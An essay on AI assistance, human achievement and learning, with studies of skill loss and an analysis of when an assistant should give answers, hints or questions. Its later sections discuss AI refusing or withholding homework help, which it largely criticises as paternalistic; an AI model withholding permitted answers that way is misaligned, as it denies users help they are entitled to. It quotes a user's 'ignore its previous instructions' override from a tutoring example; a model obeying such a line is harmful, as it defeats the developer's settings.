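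Scripter's main objection is that the argument is ambiguous. Automation will plausibly remove some opportunities for achievement, but it is much harder to show that it will leave fewer overall, because it may also create new ones. Scripter gives an example of this, called an "achievement swap", about an economist whose field used to spend a lot of time on difficult statistical calculations. Software now does most of them, so economists spend the time on the conceptual work of building models, which is also difficult and which this economist enjoys more.

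Automation can also spread achievement to more people. If AI makes diagnosis easier, a doctor in a remote area may be able to save patients who would otherwise have died. Scripter's counterexample is a technology that lets anyone cure any disease with a touch. The patients would be delighted, but curing them would be too easy to count as an achievement. Scripter expects achievement to spread if the machine takes over a subordinate task, the rest of the job is still challenging, and one person's success does not diminish another's.

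Research mathematics often fails to meet these conditions. When an assistant proves an entire conjecture, it takes over the main task and may leave little challenge. Mathematicians also compete to be first, so one person's gain is often another's loss. Swaps are more promising, because a mathematician who leaves literature searches and routine lemmas to an assistant can spend more time on the ideas. But this works only while the mathematician still has a demanding task worth doing without the assistant.

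Other philosophers disagree about what is lost. Scripter reports that Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther worry about "striving gaps", in which people lose the chance to aim seriously at a valuable result because machines already produce it. A person can still pursue the activity as a game in Suits's sense, but this does not restore the need for the result.

Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, asks whether superhuman performance by AI undermines the value of human achievement in fields such as Go. On Bradford's account it does not do so directly, because the task is just as difficult for someone who doesn't use AI. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) gives another reason not to define human achievement by what AI can't do. AI can do more and more, so anyone who uses that definition has to keep narrowing it.

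### One theorem with four amounts of help

Suppose Mira wants to prove that every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is 4 + 9. She has never seen a proof. One proof starts with a lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main one, that any such prime p divides x² + 1 for some whole number x. For example, 13 divides 5² + 1, which is 26.

The rest of the proof uses all pairs of whole numbers a and b from 0 up to the square root of p, and the remainder when a − xb is divided by p. There are more than p pairs but only p possible remainders, so two different pairs must share a remainder. Subtracting one of these pairs from the other gives two numbers A and B, not both zero and each smaller in size than the square root of p, such that A − xB is a multiple of p. Since p divides x² + 1, A² + B² is also a multiple of p. But A² + B² is more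 than zero and less than 2p, so it must equal p.

If Mira finds all of this alone, she meets Bradford's conditions. It takes a lot of effort unless she is exceptionally gifted. She understands why each step brings her closer to the proof, and that understanding leads her to it. The theorem is centuries old, but that does not make it easier for her to prove.

Suppose an assistant gives Mira the lemma with its proof, and she does the rest. This weakens the difficulty condition, because some of the hard work is gone. The competence condition is still largely met, particularly if she follows the lemma's proof and knew why she needed it. Mathematicians often take lemmas from books and colleagues, and they can acknowledge this and still take credit for the theorem. The theorem is still Mira's achievement, though a smaller one.

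How much smaller Mira's achievement is depends on what the assistant gave her. If it had suggested looking at the remainders of a − xb, it would have given away the central idea of the second half in one line. By Hurka's numbers, a proof with the seven-goal structure is worth 17 units to someone who works alone. If we count only the goals that Mira reaches herself, she has 14 units left when the assistant supplies one of the four smallest results, and nine when it supplies one of the middle results and the two below it.

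Suppose next that the assistant writes all the mathematics and Mira directs it through forty prompts. This may take her as much effort as working alone, but she shows less competence at proving the theorem, and how much less depends on the prompts. If she proposes the lemma herself, notices that a draft assumes what it is supposed to prove, and asks for another way to make A and B small, she understands a good part of how the proof came about. Ernest Ryu worked with ChatGPT in much this way. But if she only tells the assistant to try again forty times, she has almost no idea how her prompts led to a proof, however much effort she put in.

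*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that whether a tool supports or weakens a person's capacity depends on whether the person still does the producing, attempting and revising. The paper is about capacities rather than achievements, but Mira's understanding can affect the proof through the same steps. She does much of the revising if she corrects the drafts, but none of it if she only asks for another try.

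The threshold for competence varies with the activity, so Mira may fall short at proving theorems and still succeed at getting a correct proof out of an unreliable system. On Bradford's account, whether something is difficult enough to be an achievement similarly depends on how we classify the activity, which von Kriegstein finds odd. For work with AI, this seems more of an advantage, because we can ask what Mira achieved as well as whether she achieved anything. We can fairly call the proof joint work if she guided the argument, but if she only kept asking, her achievement is at most one of persistence. Better models will make both kinds of achievement rarer, because users will need to give less guidance and make fewer attempts.

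If Mira gets the proof with a single prompt, it is not her achievement, even if she checks it and finds it correct, because the prompt removed the difficulty. She did cause the proof to be produced, and she knew that asking an assistant is a good way to get one. But this makes her competent only in the sense that someone who books a helicopter to the summit is competent.

It is less clear whose achievement it is. For a theorem this old, the assistant may simply be repeating a textbook proof, in which case the credit belongs to the people who found it. If the theorem were new, the achievement might belong to the AI system itself. *Artificial achievements* argues that AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had the essential features of an achievement in Bradford's sense, and that the achievement was AlphaGo's own. It adds that such an achievement might have no value, because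 Bradford traces the value of achievements to human capacities. But it is not obvious that a program makes any effort, and Bradford's book gives us little help in deciding because it leaves effort undefined.

The developers achieved something by building the system, but they may never have thought about Mira's theorem and may know little about how their work led to this proof. Vacek argues in *AI and the gaps on the bright side of responsibility* that we can still credit people for what AI systems produce, but only by stretching ideas such as collective or proxy responsibility beyond their usual limits. In the experiments in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, however, people judged that an AI assistant shared responsibility with its user even when it was only a tool, and they praised it more than they blamed it. Those experiments are evidence of how people assign credit, but they don't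 establish who deserves it.

A new theorem that someone gets with one prompt may therefore be nobody's achievement, like an oak tree. Mira might still have achieved something before or after she sent the prompt. If she noticed the pattern in 5, 13 and 17 and came up with the statement herself, the conjecture is hers. Working through the proof until she understands it can also be difficult, and nobody else can do it for her.

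## Judging when a learner needs to do the work

If Mira is a student, her lecturer cares less about whether the proof was an achievement than about what she will be able to prove next. A week later the lecturer might ask her to show that any prime p that divides x² + 2 for some whole number x, as 11 divides 3² + 2, has the form a² + 2b². The old argument gives numbers A and B for which A² + 2B² is a multiple of p, but this time the sum is only known to be less than 3p, so it could be 2p rather than p. In that case A must be even, and dividing by two gives p = B² + 2(A/2)². A student who understood the first proof has a fair chance of finding this step, while one who only handed in the assistant's proof will probably have to ask for another.

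The proof Mira handed in shows what she can do with an assistant, while the new problem tests what she can do alone. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between performance, how well someone does during practice, and learning, the change that lasts. Even without AI, people tend to judge how much they have learned by how smoothly practice went. An assistant makes this mistake more likely because it can produce perfect work for a student who has learned nothing.

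### Why effort helps some learners and not others

In the 1990s the psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down during practice but help them remember more later. For example, students who do a mixed set of exercises have to work out which method each one needs, which they don't have to do when all the exercises are the same kind. But a difficulty only helps if the learner can overcome it and if doing so exercises what they are trying to learn. Making students write proofs with the wrong hand would slow them down without helping them learn number theory.

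One well-established desirable difficulty is retrieval practice, which means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage recalled 81 percent of it, compared with 75 percent for those who had practiced recall. After a week, rereading led to 42 percent recall and retrieval practice to 56 percent. The early test favored the method that worked worse after a week, which is a reason to be cautious about trials that test people only minutes after they stop using AI.

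In Manu Kapur's work on productive failure, students first try to solve a problem that nobody has taught them to solve, such as inventing a way to measure which soccer player scores most consistently. Almost none of them come up with the standard deviation. The teacher then explains it and compares it with their attempts. In Kapur's experiments, these students later understood the concept better than students who heard the explanation first, perhaps because they had found out for themselves what a good measure has to do. *DIY productive failure*, a study of a large undergraduate biology course, points out that almost all earlier experiments lacked a comparison group whose instructor actively guided students and gave feedback. Some of the apparent benefit of failing may therefore have come from being active. The failure is productive because an explanation follows it, so an assistant that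 never explains anything offers only the first half of Kapur's method.

Other research suggests that beginners should see solutions early. According to John Sweller's cognitive load theory, people can keep only a few new things in mind at once. A beginner who is searching for a solution has to remember the goal, the current step and the failed attempts, and may have no attention left for the pattern the exercise is meant to teach. In 1985 Sweller and Graham Cooper had some algebra students alternate between studying worked solutions and solving problems, while others solved every problem themselves. Those who studied the solutions took less time and afterward solved similar problems faster, with fewer errors. This advantage, called the worked-example effect, shrinks as learners gain experience and can eventually reverse, because someone who already knows the method learns more from practicing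 than from rereading it. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues named this reversal the expertise reversal effect.

In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven used the term "assistance dilemma" for the choice of how much help a teacher or program should give learners so that they learn as much as possible. A student who gets too much help copies without thinking, and one who gets too little may flounder, practice a mistake or give up. Koedinger and Aleven had built tutoring programs that follow a student's work and offer hints on request, so they faced this choice at every step. They called it a dilemma because both giving and withholding help have drawbacks, and no theory predicted the right amount for a particular student and problem.

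It is hard to show that adjusting help to the student works. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* describes a trial with 72 physics students. One version of a tutoring program broke every step into smaller ones, and the other did so only where a student's prior knowledge made it necessary. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned. However, the trial lasted a single class period and could have detected only a large difference.

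### Trials in which AI reduced learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the best-known trials, held at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. The researchers gave nearly a thousand students an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, a version that, instead of answers, gave hints prepared with teachers, or no AI. The trial covered about fifty classrooms in grades nine to eleven and four 90-minute math sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students then took an exam without AI.

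During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48 percent and the hint-giving version raised them by 127 percent. On the exam, which students took without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than students who had practiced without AI. Those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as students who had practiced without AI, even though the tool had more than doubled their practice grades. The hints prevented harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns that this is not evidence that they improved learning.

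Adults can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance between a score and the average). They did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

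Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, so he probably didn't set out to find harm. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, and a programmer who uses a library for months has many more chances to learn it. The paper also groups people by how they used the assistant. The four who left all the code to it averaged 39 percent on the quiz, and the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so perhaps the more curious programmers asked conceptual questions and would have learned more anyway.

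Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, paid adults to solve fraction problems online. For the first twelve problems, some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the answers. It then disappeared without warning, and they solved 57 percent of the last three, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone throughout. This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and with AI even people who could not do fractions could pass that test. When they repeated the experiment with a test before anyone had AI, the gap shrank to 71 percent against 77. The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often people skipped problems was not, so the evidence about persistence is weaker than the title suggests.

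These participants were paid the same whether their answers were right or wrong, and most had presumably studied fractions at school. So the experiment may be better evidence of how willing people are to make an effort once they are used to being given answers than of how they learn something new.

### Trials in which AI helped or made no difference

In a trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), Harvard undergraduates took two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active class and one with an AI tutor that the researchers had built for the course. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson, on a test taken immediately afterward. This is impressive because the trial compared AI with good teaching, whereas most trials compare it with no help at all. But the tutor was very different from an ordinary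 chatbot, and the test did not measure how much students would still know a month later.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit even from ordinary chatbots. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others on a test taken without it. A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), though this gap could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). The median effect in 747 randomized trials of educational programs is 0.10 standard deviations. Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, since more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules during the first test. Excluding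 everyone who did so reduces the immediate effect to 0.15 standard deviations, and nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

Participants also had different goals, which may help explain why these results look inconsistent with those from Turkey and from the programmers. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded correct test answers with lottery tickets, while Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. Students in the Middlebury trial also gained little by finishing early, and those with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. At home, a student can finish the homework in ten minutes and go out. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students did equally well in exams, and the losses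 were mainly among those who finished fastest. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a commercial math platform, where students spent less time on problems after ChatGPT appeared and learned less from them. That study compares periods and types of problem without assigning anyone to use AI, so other changes may have contributed.

Contractor and Reyes also reviewed 14 other randomized trials with students. On average, AI raised scores on tests taken without AI by 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval, 0.08 to 0.29). This is evidence against the claim that AI always harms learning, but the average depends on which trials are included. Contractor and Reyes excluded trials of working professionals and people recruited online, so the average omits Shen and Tamkin's programmers and the fraction experiments. It also omits the Harvard trial, because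 they excluded comparisons with other active teaching.

In five of the 14 trials, some students had unrestricted access to AI and others had a restricted version or guidance on how to use it. The table gives each group's score on a test taken without AI, in standard deviations above or below the score of students who never had AI.

| Students | Unrestricted access | Restricted or guided access |
|---|---|---|
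| 839 high school math students in Turkey | −0.19 | −0.01 (hints instead of answers) |
| 275 programming students in Munich | −0.01 | −0.07 (a tutor that guides students) |
| 334 students of a microeconomics text in Berlin | +0.34 | +0.13 (AI only after ten minutes of reading) |
| 572 beginners in Esperanto in Nottingham | +0.04 | −0.12 (brief written advice on learning with AI) |
| 95 undergraduates new to construction engineering | +0.09 | +0.86 (a structured series of prompts) |

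Restrictions clearly helped in Turkey and in the engineering trial, but not in the other three. The engineering trial was the smallest, and small trials produce exaggerated results more often than large ones. In Berlin, making students read on their own for ten minutes first did not help, but reading is not the same as attempting a problem. In Munich, both kinds of AI improved performance on the programming exercise but neither improved what students knew afterward, so the measured benefit depended on when students were tested.

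The evidence is too mixed to say which features of a trial predict a benefit. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the benefit did not differ significantly between subjects, types of task, lengths of use or versions of the model. Most of the trials above used models that are two or three years old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they should be better tutors, but a student who copies their answers also has fewer mistakes to notice and correct.

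The longest trial had the least dramatic result. For two years, Oreopoulos and Low followed students at 18 Tennessee middle schools who were behind in math. Some grades practiced on Khan Academy's website with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. Their math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those of other grades, about what earlier research would predict for the same website without AI. The median student messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Whether a tutor withholds answers can make little difference to students who seldom ask it for help.

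### Losing a skill one already has

Experts who rely on AI may lose skills they already have. This is a different problem from students failing to acquire a skill because they let AI do the exercises, and it needs different evidence. Most of the discussion of skill loss among experts concerns colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

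*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarizes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centers in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. If using AI caused this drop, patients examined without it were worse off than before the centers introduced it.

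But nobody assigned doctors at random to use the software, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the time of year may have mattered. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for known differences, but adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with the software and 36.3 percent after. After adjustment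 for differences between patients, these doctors were no better than at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor learned to find more polyps without the software.

The Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, so ordinary improvement over time could have hidden a decline. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The estimate for the experienced doctors is too uncertain to rule out a moderate decline. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps doctors who use the software every day become less watchful in examinations without it, and recover once they stop using it altogether.

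That would make deskilling less alarming for experts, who have a skill to recover, unlike someone who never learned to prove theorems. Neither study is strong evidence about mathematics, though, because spotting a polyp depends on attention and perception, and a doctor may do it several times a day.

### What to check before giving the answer

If a person will always have AI and can rely on its results, it may not matter what they can do alone. An economist who leaves statistical calculations to software doesn't need to be fast at doing them by hand. Unaided skill matters if there will be an exam, if the tool may be unavailable when someone needs it, or if later work builds on the skill. It also matters if the person has to judge what AI produces. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use these tools as a crutch may never develop the skills to use them well. The programmers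 in the Trio trial lost most on finding errors, a skill they would need to check an assistant's code. Being able to check the work matters less when a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step, but someone still has to decide whether the statement being proved is the right one.

The next step is to find out the learner's level. A rough test is whether they can suggest a sensible first step or solve an easier problem of the same kind. If they can't, a worked solution followed by a similar problem will probably teach them more than another hour of searching. If they can, they should usually keep going. This advice rests mainly on older research on worked examples, because AI trials have so far produced conflicting results about who benefits. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated adults kept some of their gains immediately after losing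 access to AI, while the effect for more educated adults was small and not significant. But Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which senior lawyers, but not junior ones, did better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant.

Leaving this judgment entirely to the learner is risky. Students in the Middlebury trial who had worked without AI thought using it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was about right. People may therefore judge better once they have tried AI and taken a test without it.

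Finally, learners need to know whether their attempts are right, because struggling with a problem is much less useful if a mistake goes unnoticed. AI can help with this without taking over the work. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which those who got math help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who got no help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a trial in which 968 people practiced communicating with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They did all the communicating themselves and improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

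A student whose lecturer will go through the exercise on Thursday can wait for the explanation. Someone teaching themselves from a book may have nobody else to ask, so an assistant that refuses to solve the problem for them should at least check what they have tried.

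## Finding out whether someone wants the answer or the work

Checking a learner's level makes sense only if the person is trying to learn. Most people who ask an assistant to prove or calculate something probably just want the result, and an assistant that treats them all as students will waste their time by withholding it. But if it never considers that someone might want to do the work, it will spoil some exercises and puzzles by giving away the answers. To avoid both mistakes, the assistant has to judge whether the person wants the answer or wants to find it themselves, and it may have only a two-line message to go on.

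### What the request and its setting reveal

When someone says what they want, as in "no spoilers" or "I just need the number", the assistant can usually take them at their word. Otherwise it has only indirect evidence, all of which can mislead.

Numbered parts and marks in brackets are good evidence that someone set a problem as practice for a course, but much weaker evidence that the sender wants to practice. The sender may be a parent, a lecturer writing a solution sheet, or a student who has finished and wants to compare answers. A student who has noticed that assistants are wary of homework can also retype the question without the marks.

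People who describe their own attempt seem more likely to want to finish the problem themselves. But someone who writes "I tried induction and got stuck" may also want to stop working on it. Some people mention an attempt out of habit, because mathematics forums expect them to show what they have tried. The question they end with is often better evidence. Someone who asks "Is this step right?" is asking for less help than someone who asks "How does the proof go?"

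A deadline suggests that the person wants the answer, and withholding it does more harm when time is short. But if the deadline is for an exercise, a finished proof would meet the deadline but defeat the purpose of the exercise. An exam next week is also a deadline, and it is a reason to practice.

In a professional setting, such as programming for a company, people mostly want something that works. But junior programmers also learn on the job, and those in the Trio trial learned less when an assistant could write their code. Vasiliy Neckrasov, the graduate student who wants AI to speed up his own ideas, may send similar messages to a colleague who wants a finished proof.

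Using a tutoring product is stronger evidence that someone wants to do the work, because the product was built for learning and students know that. Yet a teacher may use it to prepare a lesson, and the company may have assigned some users to it by mistake. OpenAI launched a teenage version of its chatbot in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that users are placed in it automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave*, a feature called Responsible Homework Reminder is meant to recognize homework requests and steer the student toward working out the answer. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager could get the same treatment. Age is also a poor guide to what someone wants with a given problem, since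 a 16-year-old may need a number for a shopping list and a retired engineer may be learning algebra for pleasure.

Earlier conversations can also help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a new subsection on using conversations and memories to understand people's intentions. But an AI could overgeneralize from what it remembers. Someone who wanted only hints for a chess puzzle last week may want a plain answer about mortgage interest today.

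When the assistant estimates whether someone wants the answer or the work, it should account for how common each preference is. If few people want the work, even someone who gives a strong signal of wanting it may be more likely to want the answer. Suppose one sender in 50 wants to work the problem out, and these senders are 20 times as likely as the others to mention a week of attempts. Among senders who mention a week of attempts, 20 then want the work for every 49 who want the answer, so the chance that such a sender wants the work is about 29 percent.

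### Comparing the costs of spoiling, withholding and asking

Whether 29 percent is enough to justify withholding the answer depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let p be the chance that the person wants to work the problem out, S the loss from spoiling it for someone who does, W the loss from withholding the answer from someone who wants it, and c the loss from asking which they prefer. Answering does harm only if the person wanted to work the problem out, so its expected loss is pS. Withholding does harm only if they wanted the answer, so its expected loss is (1 − p)W. The loss from asking is c in either case, provided the person replies honestly and the assistant does what they want.

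The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these losses. We assume that spoiling is quite bad (S = 10) and that a question is a minor nuisance (c = 0.5).

| Chance the person wants the work (p) | Loss from withholding (W) | Expected cost of answering | Expected cost of withholding | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.96 | 0.5 | Answer |
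| 0.02 | 20 | 0.2 | 19.6 | 0.5 | Answer |
| 0.3 | 20 | 3 | 14 | 0.5 | Ask |

With W = 2, answering is best if p is below c/S, which is 5 percent, and withholding is best if p is above 1 − c/W, which is 75 percent. The assistant should ask if p is between these values. So it should withhold the answer without asking only if it is fairly sure that the person wants the work, but even a small chance that they do is enough reason to ask before answering.

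Raising W to 20 doesn't change the best option in the table, but it matters a lot if the assistant can't ask, for example because someone has left it a batch of problems to do overnight. It must then either answer or withhold, and answering is better if p is below W/(S + W). This threshold is one in six when W is 2 and two in three when W is 20, so at p = 0.3 the assistant should withhold the answer when W is 2 and give it when W is 20. For example, a doctor who needs a dose calculated should get the number even if there is a fair chance that they would have enjoyed working it out themselves.

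The main reason to treat spoiling a problem as ordinarily worse than withholding the answer is that the assistant can give an answer later but can't take it back. Someone who wanted the answer and got a question instead has lost perhaps half a minute, while someone who wanted to solve the problem can never find the solution independently after reading it. But withholding can also do lasting damage, such as when a deadline passes or a discouraged student gives up.

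This asymmetry also suggests that giving a small hint and offering the full solution is often better than asking. People who wanted the answer have to send one more message, a loss of about c. Those who wanted the work lose only what the hint gave away, h. The expected loss is (1 − p)c + ph, which is lower than c whenever h is. With p = 0.3 and h = 0.2, it is 0.41, compared with 0.5 for asking. If the hint contains the main idea, h is much larger and the assistant would do better to ask.

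Asking someone whether they want the answer can give part of it away. Suppose an amateur is trying to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, starting from zero. The pattern first fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 41². If the assistant asks whether the amateur would like to see where the pattern fails, it reveals that the pattern fails. The assistant can safely ask whether the amateur would like a hint or the whole solution, because it could ask that about any problem.

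Asking once at the start of an evening of puzzles is fine, but most people would find the tenth question irritating, so the assistant should ask about the whole session and remember the reply. The reply is evidence of what the person wants at that moment, which may differ from what is good for them or from what they will later wish they had chosen. The model does not specify which of these should count.

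### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both address this in their documents on how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, says Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them." It also says helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", which rules out doing only what the message literally requests. These two aims conflict when a student who wants to become a good mathematician asks for a finished proof.

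The constitution's test for relying on Claude is whether the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can just write it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve. The test seems right, but Claude has to guess what the person would conclude, and they may never reflect on it. The people who build AI systems probably also enjoy solving problems more than most users do, so a model that picked up their tastes could easily overestimate how many users would rather do the work.

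OpenAI's latest Model Spec, from October 29, 2026, is more explicit about the danger of guessing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency, "risking paternalism or worse." OpenAI does want GPT, as it calls the model, to consider how a person might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think. GPT may point out that a harder choice would better serve the person's "deeper commitments." But it should not treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide as a decision they have already made. If GPT suspects that a student will regret asking for the proof, it can say so, but the student decides whether to get the proof.

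Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. One example of something a user might regret is sending an angry email, and few people would mind a quick reminder first. It is harder to say what GPT should do when a tired student asks at midnight for the last proof on a problem sheet, for the third week in a row.

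In tutoring products, OpenAI ranks the developer's instructions above the user's. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, gives the example of a developer who sets up a math tutor for ninth-grade students and tells the model to give hints one step at a time, never the full solution. The user then tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and solve the entire problem. OpenAI prefers that the model keep giving hints. Someone with a good reason to want the full solution, such as a parent who has to explain it to a child, can get it from an ordinary chatbot. Developers still ranked above users in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and Mowshowitz found the ranking fundamentally unchanged in the latest version of the spec.

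Users have more say outside such products. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules in the Spec are defaults that users and developers can change. A user of the ordinary chatbot can therefore ask for either hints or answers. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the Spec is better evidence of what the company intends than of what a student will get.

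A fixed rule such as "never solve homework" would be easier to check. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable but generally prefer judgment, because rules fail in situations that nobody anticipated. They also worry that a model trained on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help even to people who don't need it, might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person. A model trained to refuse every problem that looks like homework might similarly learn to distrust students. Still, a school that pays for an AI tutor may reasonably prefer a rule, because it wants to know in advance that the tutor won't write students' essays.

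### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do something or stop them from doing it. An assistant that declines to write a proof isn't forcing anyone, and people have no general right to have their exercises done for them. So declining may not seem paternalistic.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin described how refusing to help someone can be paternalistic. Suppose you ask a friend to help you build some shelves. If they refuse because they are busy, that is no insult. But if they refuse because they think you depend too much on other people and should learn to do it yourself, they are substituting their judgment for yours on a matter that is yours to decide. An AI assistant is never too busy to write a proof. When it refuses a harmless request that it could easily fulfill,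 and nobody else has a stake in the answer, the reason is usually that someone thinks the refusal is good for the user.

The friend at least knows you. An AI company sets one policy for millions of people it has never met, and some of them will have good reasons to want the answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. Under that policy, an OpenAI model couldn't justify refusing to give people proofs on the grounds that the world would be better if they practiced more.

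However, an assistant can respect someone's choice and still warn them about it. Mill thought it permissible to stop someone from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because they presumably didn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge was only risky, he thought they should get a warning and then decide for themselves. Joel Feinberg later defended a similar position, "soft paternalism", which permits interference only when a choice is not informed or not voluntary. Many students are poorly informed in this sense, since they judge how much they have learned by how smoothly the work went. With adults, it seems about right for an assistant to say that people who let AI do their practice problems have sometimes done worse in the exam, and then to give the answer if they still want it.

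Mill did not extend his principle to children, which makes it easier to defend a version for teenagers that gives hints first, though the argument is stronger for a 13-year-old doing algebra than for a 17-year-old doing a crossword.

### Earlier commitments

Sometimes the person has asked the assistant to hold back. Refusing them later may then carry out their own judgment instead of overriding it.

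Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* explains how someone can want a thing and also want not to act on that want. He describes an addict who craves a drug but wishes that the craving would not move him. The craving is a first-order desire, and the wish is a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have or act on. Similarly, an amateur may long to see the solution to a puzzle but hope not to give in, and handing over the solution would frustrate that hope.

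Frankfurt thought that people identify with the desires they want to act on, and that these best represent their will. Gary Watson objected that second-order desires are just more desires, and that it is unclear why being about other desires should give them special authority. For example, someone might want to finish a puzzle alone out of vanity, but want to see the solution out of curiosity about the mathematics. The assistant can't observe second-order desires, so its best evidence is usually what the person said earlier.

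In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The crew obeys him by tightening the ropes when he begs. Psychiatrists and ethicists use "Ulysses contract" for an arrangement in which someone with, for example, bipolar disorder asks while well to be treated during a future episode, even if they refuse treatment at that point.

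Both arrangements have features that a request for hints usually lacks. Ulysses foresaw exactly what he would demand and told the crew how to respond. He had good reason to think the song would distort his judgment, and he would have died if the crew had obeyed his later order. Someone tired of a puzzle is in no such danger. They may even know more than when they started, such as that the remaining work is a tedious list of cases.

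If someone only asked "Can I have a hint?" and now demands the answer, the assistant should give it to them. They want something different now, and they never committed to solving the problem themselves.

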